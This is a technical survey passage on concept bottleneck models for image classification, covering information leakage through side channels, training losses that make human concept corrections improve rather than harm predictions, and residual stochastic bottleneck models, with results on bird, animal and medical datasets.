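Espinosa Zarlenga's main tests used an incomplete version of CUB, with 22 of its 112 concepts. With the usual training, the accuracy of four models stayed flat or fell as he corrected more concepts: a joint CBM that passes on logits, a hybrid CBM with 500 free dimensions, a post-hoc CBM with a residual, and a CEM without RandInt. With all 112 concepts, corrections raised the accuracy of all four, though less than they did for an independently trained CBM. When he added L_int to the training loss, corrections also raised the accuracy of all four on the incomplete version.

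He examined the hybrid most closely because its 500 free dimensions give it ample room to leak. With λ_int = 5, it classified 73.3% of species correctly without corrections, against 47.6% for the low-leakage baseline, an independently trained CBM. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well, with a mean ROC-AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the baseline. With only some concepts corrected, the hybrid was more accurate than the baseline with all 22 corrected.

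To check whether the hybrid used the concepts in the same way as the baseline, he compared the weights of their linear label predictors. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists.

| Compared with the independent CBM | Shared units among the top five |
|---|---|
| Another independent CBM with a different random seed | 4.45 |
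| Hybrid CBM trained with L_int | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM trained without L_int | 2.01 |

Although the hybrid had 522 units, its five largest weights for a species nearly always belonged to the same concepts as the baseline's. This was also true for other numbers of top weights. Without L_int, most of the overlap disappeared.

The overlap doesn't show how much the free dimensions contribute. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the accuracy figures imply that they often do. If the hybrid could do no better than the independent CBM using its 22 concepts alone, losing the free dimensions would lower its accuracy by at least 25.7 points, so its Sidechannel Independence Score could be at most 74.3%. About a quarter or more of its answers would then depend on the unnamed dimensions, even though it gives the named concepts sensible weights.

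Espinosa Zarlenga also tested training without the concept error. He took an ordinary network, assigned 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer to the 22 concepts, and trained it with only the label error and L_int. During the L_int pass, he overwrote each assigned neuron with the true concept value. Nothing else in training linked these neurons to the concepts, yet correcting them at test time raised the network's accuracy. Their outputs also came to resemble the concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

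L_int probably trains the label predictor to treat a 1 in the "black beak" neuron as a sign that the beak is black, and the ordinary label error then trains the encoder to output a 1 when it is. The result is weaker than concept training, which reaches about 94%, so a user would still need the concept error for trustworthy explanations.

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the main experiments on CUB with all 312 attributes, AwA2 with nine concepts, the SUN scenes, and CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts from an automated pipeline. On all four datasets, models whose leaked information survives a correction, such as hybrids and CEMs, became highly responsive to corrections when trained with L_int.

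### The case against leakage

Havasi and colleagues disagree, arguing that leakage makes the concept scores ambiguous. If the score for "fur" also depends on whether the encoder detects a cat, a person who sees 0.9 can't tell whether it reflects the presence of fur or of a cat.

In their measurements on CUB, a jointly trained soft CBM with a very low weight on the concept error (0.01) identified 82.1% of the birds but got every concept right on only 0.1% of the photographs. Correcting the concepts made such models less accurate because it removed the information encoded in the predicted concept values, which the label predictor relied on.

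This evidence counts against leakage inside the concept values much more than against a separate channel. Havasi and colleagues recommend using a side channel when accuracy comes first and a partial explanation is enough, and switching it off when a person must know every concept behind the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage is closely related to this side channel.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe that the concept error rewards a unit for containing its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. Their stricter method, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty with weight γ that is proportional to the squared distance between each unit and a fixed value, +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent.

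The encoder described earlier gives "black beak" a score of 0.99 on ravens and 0.80 on crows. As logits these are 4.6 and 1.4, both 1.6 away from +3. The penalty pulls both toward +3 until the difference that signals size is gone.

Almudévar and colleagues tested what remains in the bottleneck by measuring how much of the uncertainty about an unlisted property it removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal. They used two datasets of simple object images, MPI3D and Shapes3D, among others, to separate unlisted properties that affect the label from ones that don't.

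| | MPI3D, relevant | MPI3D, irrelevant | Shapes3D, relevant | Shapes3D, irrelevant | Task accuracy, MPI3D | Task accuracy, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CEM | 43.2% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 40.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

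On Shapes3D, the CEM kept more information about the irrelevant property (orientation) than about the relevant ones (floor and wall colour). Benign leakage allows this because its two conditions, sufficiency and localisation, concern only information about the label. A residual can meet both and still carry any amount of unrelated detail. The intervention loss doesn't remove that detail either.

The accuracy columns show that increasing purity lowers accuracy when the concepts carry little information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that a drop in accuracy with equally good concept predictions means the model relies less on information outside the listed concepts. The loss was much smaller on real photographs. With 12 groups of bird attributes as concepts, the strongest penalty gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network. Lighter penalties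 caused almost no loss there and gave the best response to corrections of any model they tested.

A side channel can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason, such as water behind a gull. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate but notes that all neural networks can learn shortcuts. The side channel makes them harder to deal with, however. If a CBM without one infers "webbed feet" from the water, a birdwatcher can see the wrong concept and correct it, whereas if a free dimension encodes the water, there is no labeled concept to inspect or correct. In a related failure called leakage poisoning, the unnamed part of the representation keeps distorting the answer after the user has corrected everything else.

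### Does a non-leaky model explain any more?

Havasi, Almudévar, Parisini and their colleagues all object that a user can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of every model with an incomplete concept set. He argues that if the concepts don't determine the species, even a non-leaky model only partly explains its answer. He sees little reason to choose a non-leaky model when a leaky one offers an equally partial explanation and much higher accuracy.

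The reply conflates explaining the bird's true species with explaining the model's prediction. A hard CBM whose only concepts are "black wings" and "black beak", and which predicts "crow" whenever both are present, will misclassify a raven. The concepts can't explain why the bird is a raven, but they fully explain why the model predicted "crow", and anyone with the two concept values and the weights can reproduce that prediction. Formally, H(Y|C) is greater than zero while H(Ŷ|Ĉ) is zero, where Ŷ is the model's prediction.

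A leaky model can classify a raven and a crow correctly while displaying the same two concepts for both, so the user can't see why the answers differ. The concepts displayed by a non-leaky model therefore explain more of its predictions, even when the concept set is incomplete.

This also provides the testable criterion that Espinosa Zarlenga says the critics lack. He calls their claims unfalsifiable because they rarely define interpretability, and he shows that a well-trained hybrid does no worse on concept ROC-AUC, response to corrections or the ranking of weights. None of these measures tests whether the displayed concepts determine the prediction. SIS comes close to testing this, and based on the accuracy figures above, the hybrid would fail for at least a quarter of the photographs.

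A prediction that meets the criterion is still no better explained than the concepts it follows from, and a user can't see why the encoder decided that the wings were black. The criterion is also strict about what counts as non-leaky. Espinosa Zarlenga's baseline passes soft probabilities to its label predictor, so a user who sees only "present" or "absent" can't always reproduce its answers either.

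The better model then depends on the job. For sorting bird photographs, most people would probably prefer the one that gets 26 more answers right per hundred. Someone who has to justify each decision from the listed concepts needs a model whose answer follows from them, even if it is wrong more often. Havasi and colleagues' design serves both uses, since the user can choose for each prediction whether to include the side channel. Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar design as future work. It would keep their minimal CBM's penalty on the named units and add one separate variable for the missing task information, making the model a hybrid with clean concept values.

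## When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

The intervention loss L_int trains a model for the case where a user has corrected every listed concept. A person shown 50 concepts will more likely correct two or three, a case L_int doesn't cover. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues showed that correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse than correcting none. One of them, Espinosa Zarlenga, had argued four months earlier that leakage can be benign, so the paper partly revises his position.

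### Harm after some corrections and harm after all

Suppose a model recognises water birds with the score 4 × webbed feet + 4 × long bill − 2, where a positive score means "water bird". The photograph shows a heron, which has a long bill and unwebbed feet, but the encoder predicts webbed feet and a short bill. The two mistakes cancel, so the score is 2 and the answer is right. A birdwatcher who corrects the feet lowers the score to −2, and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the bill as well brings the score back to 2. If the birdwatcher had corrected the bill first, the score would have risen to 6 and then returned to 2, and the answer would have stayed right.

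Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm for a whole dataset. Let R_S be the average loss when the concepts in a set S have their true values, while the other concept values and the side channel stay as the network computed them. The harm of correcting S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse. Endpoint harm is η when S contains every listed concept, and partial harm is η for any smaller set. Correcting the heron's feet would count as harmful only if correcting "webbed feet" raised the average loss over all the test photographs.

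Earlier studies had also found that corrections could fail to help or even increase the error. In 2020, Koh and colleagues found that corrections did not help a jointly trained model that put far more weight on the label than on the concepts. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested corrections only on bird photographs whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting value. They traced this to a common practice of setting concepts to "absent" when the annotators could not see the relevant part of the bird. Those values were wrong, whereas the harm that Verghese and colleagues study can occur even when the corrected values are true. That harm also occurs on ordinary test images, unlike leakage poisoning.

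### How many concepts people correct

Some concepts are much harder to correct than others. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) asked medical experts how hard each concept in a chest x-ray is to judge, and set the costs at 1 for very easy concepts, 3 for moderate ones and 10 for very difficult ones. With a budget of 10, a person reading the x-ray could judge ten very easy concepts or one very difficult one.

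Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied how people use sliders to change concept values. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs with the help of a CBM that had 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Only seven clinicians changed any concepts. They made changes in about 32 of the 120 diagnoses, with an average of 2.5 concepts changed each time. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice, and those who used the sliders changed 2.4 concepts per case.

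The model's accuracy mostly did not improve after these changes, even though they generally left the concept values as accurate as before or more so. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. These results are weak evidence that correcting concepts harms predictions, because nearly half of the clinicians' changes were experiments with the sliders rather than corrections. They are better evidence of how few concepts people correct, since people who could have corrected 22 rarely corrected more than three.

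### A true value that misleads the label predictor

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation. Theorem 1 of Verghese and colleagues concerns a model whose concept encoder is wrong with some probability p below one half. For any bound, there is a task and a model that satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, yet replacing the predicted concept with its true value raises the average squared error by more than that bound.

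Their proof builds such a model. The label is a number, Y = C + bU, where C is a listed concept, U is a missing one, and each is an independent coin flip. Take b = 3 and p = 0.1. The side channel stores Z = Ĉ XOR U, which is 0 if the predicted concept and the missing one agree and 1 if they differ. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Ĉ with Z, and outputs

Ĉ + 3 × (Ĉ XOR Z)

As long as nobody changes Ĉ, the comparison gives the right U even when Ĉ is wrong, and the error in Ĉ puts the prediction off by 1. When a user corrects the concept, Z still holds the result of the comparison with the old value, so the label predictor recovers the wrong U and the prediction is off by 3. The table lists all the cases in which the encoder makes a mistake.

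| True C | Missing U | Predicted Ĉ | Side channel Z | True Y | Prediction before correction | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the other 90% of cases, the encoder is right and a correction changes nothing, so the average squared error rises from 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 to 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. A model that updated Z along with the concept would avoid the problem.

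With these numbers the side channel is far from sufficient. The missing concept carries one bit of information, and Z supplies only 0.53 bits of it given the true C. The gap equals the entropy of an event with probability p, so it closes only as the encoder's mistakes become rare. Keeping the harm large then requires a larger b. With p = 0.001 and b = 100, the gap is 0.011 bits and the squared error rises from 0.001 to 10.

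An error of 10 is small here because the labels now run from 0 to 101, and always guessing their average would give an error of about 2,500. Relative to that baseline, the harm in this construction is always less than 4p, so it shrinks as sufficiency improves. The share of exactly correct predictions doesn't change, because the correction makes predictions that were already slightly wrong more wrong. The theorem rules out a guarantee that corrections never hurt, but it doesn't show that nearly benign leakage can seriously reduce a classifier's accuracy.

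L_int would also discourage this model. With Z = Ĉ XOR U, no label predictor can get the squared error below 0.81 once the true C has replaced Ĉ. If the side channel stored U itself, the error after correction could be zero, so training with L_int favours that solution. The proof therefore counts against the two conditions as a definition of "benign" but leaves open how well L_int works in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga's caveat was that a label predictor might ignore the concepts, whereas here it uses the concept and the correction makes its answer worse.

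### Penalising corrections that raise the loss

With 50 concepts there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, about a quadrillion, and L_int trains on one of them. Verghese and colleagues want the average loss never to rise when a user corrects one more concept, whichever ones the user has corrected already. If that held at every step, no sequence of corrections could be harmful. They add a second term to the training loss, the monotonic intervention loss:

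L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)

Here ℓ_S is the loss on one training example with the concepts in S corrected, and i is one further concept. Training estimates the average as follows:

1. Draw the number of concepts already corrected, with every number from none to all but one equally likely.
2. Put the concepts in random order. The first ones form S, and the next one is i.
3. Compute the loss with S corrected, then again with i corrected too.
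4. Add the increase to the penalty if the loss rose, and add nothing if it fell.

The researchers drew five such steps for each batch of training data, and drawing more helped little. In the heron example, correcting the feet first lowers the probability of "water bird" from 0.88 to 0.12, which raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13, so the penalty is 2. Correcting the bill next lowers the loss, so it adds no penalty.

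The calculation treats the predicted concept values as constants, so the penalty can't change them. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by altering the concept predictions, even if that made them less accurate. When Verghese and colleagues removed this safeguard in their synthetic study, concept error rose markedly. The penalty still trains the side channel and the label predictor to give sensible labels when some concept values are true and others are predicted.

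### Five known concepts in every order

In the synthetic study, Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs to predict a yes-or-no label from 64 noisy measurements. Each model had five supervised concepts and five free dimensions. The label depended on the five supervised concepts and on 2 to 15 others for which the models received no labels. A parameter ω, between 0.1 and 0.9, set how much weight these other concepts had. Because the study was small, the researchers tested all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders after training.

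With neither loss, 84% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state. With L_int, correcting every concept improved the predictions on average, but correcting only some could still make them worse. Adding L_mono cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced the harm after full correction less than L_int did, so the researchers recommend using both. At moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

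Giving the unknown concepts more weight raised endpoint harm and made harmful orders more common, but had no detectable effect on the largest partial harm.

### Eighty concept lists for birds

On CUB, Verghese and colleagues wanted lists of equal length that left out different amounts of information. They drew 210 lists of 50 attributes, some favouring attributes that help to identify species and some favouring attributes that don't, and gave each a pre-model incompleteness score:

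Ω = (loss of a linear classifier using the true concepts) / (loss of a classifier that knows only how common each species is)

A score near 0 means that the 50 concepts nearly determine the species, and 1 means that they don't help predict it. Lower is therefore better, unlike with a completeness score, and computing it doesn't require a trained CBM. The researchers sorted the lists into ten bands by score and took eight from each, which gave 80 lists with scores between 0.60 and 0.86. With 200 species, the denominator is about 5.3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones), so even the best list left a loss of about 3.2. Results from these lists therefore provide little evidence about nearly complete ones.

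For each list, the researchers trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 free dimensions: one normally, one with L_int, and one with both L_int and L_mono. All three took their input from a frozen image network. The researchers corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for every model, and called an order harmful if any intermediate state raised the average loss.

L_int brought endpoint harm down from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything now helped slightly. The table shows what adding L_mono changed.

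| Average over 80 lists | L_int alone | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm (nats) | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy without corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

Ordinary training gave 77.94% accuracy and a concept error of 0.1410, so training with the combined losses did not reduce accuracy but made concept predictions slightly worse. As in the synthetic study, concept lists that left out more information tended to have more harmful orders, though the link was modest. A list one standard deviation more incomplete had about a fifth of a standard deviation more harmful orders.

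These harms are tiny. A rise of 0.0054 nats lowers the probability that the model typically gives to the right species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.500 to 0.497. The count of harmful orders doesn't reflect how small the harms are, because it includes any order with a rise above 0.00000001 nats. About half of the orders still contained such a rise after training with both losses.

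The test may also include states that few users would create. It corrected attributes one at a time instead of in groups, so a bird could lose "red wing" when "black wing" had not yet been corrected. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate states are implausible, and that real users choose which concepts to check instead of checking them in random order.

### Lower harm without better predictions

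Harm compares a model with its own uncorrected predictions, so a model can have lower harm because those predictions are worse. Suppose model A's loss is 0.740 without corrections and at most 0.745 when only some concepts are corrected, which makes its harm 0.005. If model B's loss is 0.746 throughout, its harm is zero, even though A has the lower loss at every point.

A month after the harm paper, Lai, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in the monotonic loss (*When Lower Harm Misleads*, 2026). They generated 80 new concept lists by the same procedure, trained the models again, adjusted each model's overall confidence on validation data, and then measured the loss itself as well as the harm. The table shows the effect of adding L_mono to L_int.

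| Effect of adding L_mono | Change |
|---|---|
| Harmful orders | −39.5 points |
| Largest partial harm | −0.0039 nats |
| Loss before any correction | +0.0049 nats |
| Loss during partial correction | +0.0047 nats |
| Loss after every correction | +0.0054 nats |

The first two rows closely reproduce the published result. But L_mono raised all three losses on every one of the 80 lists. The increase was about the same before any correction as afterwards, so the corrected predictions had not improved. On this dataset, L_mono removed a small harm but raised the loss by a similarly small amount, and accuracy without corrections fell by only 0.06 points.

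The penalty also made the models respond less to corrections. To isolate this effect, Lai and colleagues fixed the uncorrected predictions and trained only the weights that determine how a correction changes the species scores. With the penalised weights, single-concept corrections produced 8.5% of the original harm and 9.3% of the original benefit.

A much simpler method, applied to the models trained with L_int alone, did nearly as well. It multiplied every change that a correction made to the species scores by a constant, typically 0.13. The largest partial harm then matched that of the penalised models, and the loss was lower before, during and after correction. L_mono kept one advantage, since the loss rose at some point in 45% of its correction orders, compared with 61% for the scaled-down models.

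One cause may be that L_mono penalises rises in loss on individual photographs, although its purpose is to prevent rises in the average loss. Most swans are white, so learning that a bird isn't white should make "swan" less likely, which improves predictions on average. But for a photograph of a black swan, the same accurate correction raises the loss, and L_mono penalises it. The model can avoid the penalty by relying less on "white" for every bird. Lai and colleagues found that, in models trained with L_mono, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps that lowered the average loss.

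In a synthetic example where every correction lowered the average loss, a strong enough penalty made the best-fitting model stop using its concepts at all. A version of the penalty that applied only when the average loss rose left the model unchanged, but the researchers did not test it on photographs.

Verghese and colleagues gave the penalty, L_mono, a weight of 100. Lai and colleagues tried weights of 1 and 3, which gave 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm with no measurable change in the loss during partial correction. They also trained on partially corrected examples without the penalty, which lowered that loss by 0.005 to 0.007 nats but did not reduce harm.

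A similar trade-off appeared in breast ultrasound, where the concepts are descriptors of a lesion such as its shape and margin. The harmful part of the corrections' effect is the average rise in loss, counting falls as zero, and the useful part is the average fall, counting rises as zero. One set of models was trained on the average loss over possible corrections to each image, and another on the worst loss. Worst-case training reduced the harmful part in all 21 combinations of training and test data, but it reduced the useful part by more each time. On one dataset of 732 cases, the harmful part shrank by 0.039 nats and the useful part by 0.073, so the loss after correction was 0.034 higher.

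Those figures come from giving both sets of models the same uncorrected predictions, so they compare how the models respond to corrections, not how the complete systems perform. The models also predicted concepts poorly on that dataset, doing worse than always choosing the most common value of each descriptor. In cases where the average-trained models got more than two thirds of the descriptors right, the researchers found no clear difference in loss between the two kinds of training.

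## Updating the side channel when a concept is corrected

When a birdwatcher corrects "large" for a misjudged raven, the rule 2 × large + 10 × z − 6 still gives "crow", because z, the side channel's own estimate of size, stays at 0.1. The intervention loss L_int addresses this by changing the weights. Another option is to let the correction change z too, just as a person who learns that a bird is larger than it looked would reconsider anything they had concluded from its apparent size.

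Most designs compute the side channel from the photograph and don't update it when a concept is corrected. In Havasi and colleagues' chain of concepts, a correction changes the other named concepts but not the side channel z. Verghese and colleagues think this helps explain why corrections can do harm. The label predictor learns from concepts and side-channel values that come from the same photograph, so changing only the concepts can produce a combination unlike anything in training. In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues introduced the residual stochastic concept bottleneck model (Res-SCBM), which updates both the concepts and the side channel.

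### One distribution for all the concepts

Res-SCBMs extend the stochastic CBM (SCBM). *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) illustrates the SCBM with a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. If the network misses "primary colour: yellow" and a user corrects it, an SCBM raises the predicted probability of "yellow crown", while an ordinary CBM leaves it unchanged.

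An SCBM does this by predicting all the concept logits together. For each photograph, the network outputs a multivariate Gaussian distribution over the logits, defined by a mean for each logit and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. The model draws 100 sets of logits from this distribution, turns each logit into a probability, draws a yes-or-no value for each concept and averages the resulting label predictions. When a user corrects one logit, a standard formula gives the new distribution of the others. The chain of Havasi and colleagues took about 15 times as long as an SCBM to process the bird test set.

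The covariance matrix can be shared across the dataset or specific to each photograph. On the full CUB list, the photograph-specific version identified the species correctly in 69.9% of photographs and the shared version in 68.2%, against 67.7% for a hard CBM. SCBMs also gained more from the first few corrections than a hard CBM, the chain or a CEM. Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained the CEM without RandInt because the other models had no practice on corrections, so the comparison doesn't show the CEM at its best.

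*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a separate learned module that updates the remaining concepts after each correction and works with many kinds of concept-based models.

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses a causal graph instead. A stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) treats a correction as evidence, so correcting "lung cancer" to true would raise the predicted probability that the patient smokes. Under a causal reading, the same correction would leave smoking unchanged, because cancer doesn't cause smoking. The evidence reading seems better for repairing a wrong concept prediction, since the correction is information about this patient. The causal reading suits questions about what would happen if a concept's true value were changed.

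Chen and Zhao found little difference between their model and the alternatives, including an SCBM, on most datasets with ordinary inputs. On handwritten digits turned upside down, their model was 23 points ahead of the next best after one correction. Its causal part doesn't depend on the image, which probably helped. An SCBM computes its means, and often its covariances, with the network that makes errors on the upside-down digits. A Res-SCBM has the same weakness.

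### Adding the residual to the distribution

Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggested, as future work, including a side channel in the covariance matrix, and Marcou and colleagues did this with the Res-SCBM. The Res-SCBM adds unlabelled residual logits, usually 20, to the same Gaussian as the concept logits. It converts both sets of logits to binary values and passes them to a linear label predictor.

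Suppose "large" is the only concept, and one residual has come to track a wedge-shaped tail, which ravens have and crows lack. For a photograph of a raven, the mean logit is −1 for "large" and 0.5 for the residual. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. A birdwatcher says that the bird is large, and the model sets the concept logit to 2. The residual then changes as follows:

1. The concept logit has moved by 2 − (−1) = 3.
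2. The residual's mean moves by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, from 0.5 to 2.3.
3. The residual's variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, because knowing the bird's size removes some of the doubt about its tail.

At the mean, the probability of a wedge-shaped tail rises from 62% to 91%. If the covariance were zero, the residual would stay at 0.5, as in a hybrid CBM.

In general, if the user corrects every concept, the residual logits have

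new mean = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

new covariance = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

Here μ_c and μ_r are the original means of the concept and residual logits, and z_c holds the corrected concept logits. Σ_cc and Σ_rr are the covariances within each group, and Σ_rc and Σ_cr are the covariances between them. If the user corrects only some concepts, the same formula updates the remaining concepts along with the residuals.

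The inverse Σ_cc⁻¹ stops the model from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the list also includes "long wings", which has the same mean and variance as "large", a covariance of 0.8 with "large" and a covariance of 0.6 with the residual. Correcting either logit alone to 2 moves the residual by 1.8, but correcting both moves it by 2.0 rather than 3.6, because the second correction mostly repeats the information in the first.

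### Turning a true value into a logit

The formula needs a finite logit, but a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite one. Marcou and colleagues therefore use the same percentile rule as Koh and colleagues, who called it ad hoc. The rule uses the 5th percentile of the training predictions for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the rule can push the other logits in the wrong direction. If the network already gives "large" a logit of 2.5 and the 95th percentile corresponds to 2, confirming "large" lowers its logit by 0.5. In the example above, the residual would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, as if the user had given evidence against a large bird.

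This could happen often on CUB. A typical bird concept is present in about one photograph in ten, so if the encoder ranks the training photographs well, the 95th percentile of its values falls near the middle of the photographs that show the concept. About half of those photographs would already have a higher value than the one assigned when a user confirms the concept.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99% confidence region around the predicted logits for the values that best fit the user's corrections, and let each logit move only toward the user's correction. On CUB, the percentile rule worked, but this method made corrections more effective. Marcou and colleagues used percentiles for both SCBMs and Res-SCBMs, so their results may understate both models' performance.

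### Accuracy with incomplete concepts

A Res-SCBM trains with the SCBM's loss plus L_int. To compute L_int, the model sets the concepts to their true values, updates the residual with the formula above and measures the label error. In a hybrid CBM trained with L_int, by contrast, the residual stays as the network computed it. The table gives task accuracy before any correction.

| | CUB | CUB, incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2, incomplete |
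|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM with RandInt | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without L_int | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

On incomplete CUB, modelling how the 22 concepts vary together makes the SCBM only about a point more accurate than a hard CBM. Adding 20 residual values raises accuracy by 15 points, and L_int raises it by another 4. On incomplete AwA2, the residual brings the model within a point of an ordinary network (92.5%), so L_int has little room to improve accuracy. Mean concept ROC-AUC was at least 97.5% on all four datasets, similar to the other models.

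The gains come from the unnamed values, so the model still depends on them. If a Res-SCBM without its residual did no better than an SCBM, its Sidechannel Independence Score on incomplete AwA2 could be at most 76.6%.

The Res-SCBM's accuracy rose as Marcou and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts. On incomplete CUB, it passed 90% with every concept corrected, close to the CEM, while a linear classifier on the true concepts alone gets 84.9%. The Res-SCBM was ahead of the CEM after the first few corrections, which matters because people rarely make more than a few, but it was already 3.4 points ahead before any correction. Marcou and colleagues didn't compare it with IntCEM or MixCEM, the CEM variants designed to respond better to corrections.

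The results on AwA2 were weaker. The full list of 85 concepts determines the animal, and a linear classifier gets 100% from the true values. The Res-SCBM stayed below that even after every concept was corrected. On both versions of AwA2, the first few corrections slightly lowered the average concept ROC-AUC, which then recovered. The SCBM's ROC-AUC dipped in the same way on the full list. Badly chosen logits from the percentile rule may be a cause, but Marcou and colleagues didn't test this.

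### The update or the loss?

Marcou and colleagues trained Res-SCBMs on incomplete CUB with 20 and 500 residual values, each with and without L_int, to test whether a larger residual would override corrections.

| Residual values | Without L_int | With L_int |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accuracy rises with corrections | Accuracy rises more |
| 500 | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy rises about as much as with 20 |

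All four models had similar concept ROC-AUC curves, so the difference comes from how the label predictor uses the concepts, not from how well the encoder predicts them.

Corrections did almost nothing in the model with 500 residual values and no L_int, even though it had the Gaussian update, so the update alone is not enough to make a large side channel respond to corrections. L_int may be enough without the update, since it made the 500-dimension hybrid CBM of Espinosa Zarlenga respond to corrections even though they left its side channel unchanged.

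No published test isolates the effect of the update when L_int is also used. One such test would set the covariances between concepts and residuals to zero in a trained Res-SCBM and compare its intervention curve with the original. Training a second model with those covariances fixed at zero would show whether the label predictor can do without them.

The nearest evidence comes from *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025), which froze a trained CBM and added only a module that predicts the covariance between concepts. On the full CUB list, the area under the intervention curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.955 for the CBM and 0.968 with the module. Training the module on corrected concepts raised the area to 0.970, so most of the gain came from the covariance and little from training on corrections.

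That result may not carry over to residuals. The model had no side channel, and in CUB all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so knowing one correct concept helps a lot in predicting the others. The model also learns directly from the concept labels which concepts go together. Residuals have no labels, so a Res-SCBM can learn how they vary with the concepts only from the error in its class predictions.

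### When the covariance is too small to matter

The update needs covariance within a single photograph, and Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not learn much of it. Across a dataset, "large" and the wedge-tail residual might rise and fall together because the network gives both high means for ravens and low means for crows. The covariance matrix instead describes whether, for a given photograph, a higher value of one would make a higher value of the other more likely. If the network predicts the tail residual with little variance, the covariance can be close to zero, and correcting the size then barely changes the residual.

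One term in the training loss also works against the update by penalising off-diagonal entries in the inverse covariance matrix. This encourages the model to treat most pairs of logits as unrelated unless the data show a dependence. Marcou and colleagues plotted the covariances for two animal photographs and found that the patterns differed between residuals and between photographs. The plots show that the model learned some dependence, but they don't show how far a typical correction moves a residual.

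A residual that is independent of the concepts would not need updating when a concept is corrected. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) minimise the mutual information between residual and concepts, and report that this restores the model's reliance on its concepts without lowering accuracy on five datasets, including CUB and CelebA. In their 2023 experiments, they had found a loss of 3 points on CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage also requires a separate residual, whereas the Gaussian update requires a residual that partly depends on the concepts. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same task.

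### Cost and untested cases

The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts and 20 residuals it has 903 distinct entries, and with 500 residuals it has 136,503. The Res-SCBM predicts a new set of entries for every photograph.

Marcou and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. The 3.4-point lead over the CEM on incomplete CUB is about twice the CEM's standard deviation of 1.7 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. They also used only ordinary test images. The updated residual still starts from a mean that the network computed from the photograph, so noise could distort it in much the same way it distorts a CEM's vectors in leakage poisoning.

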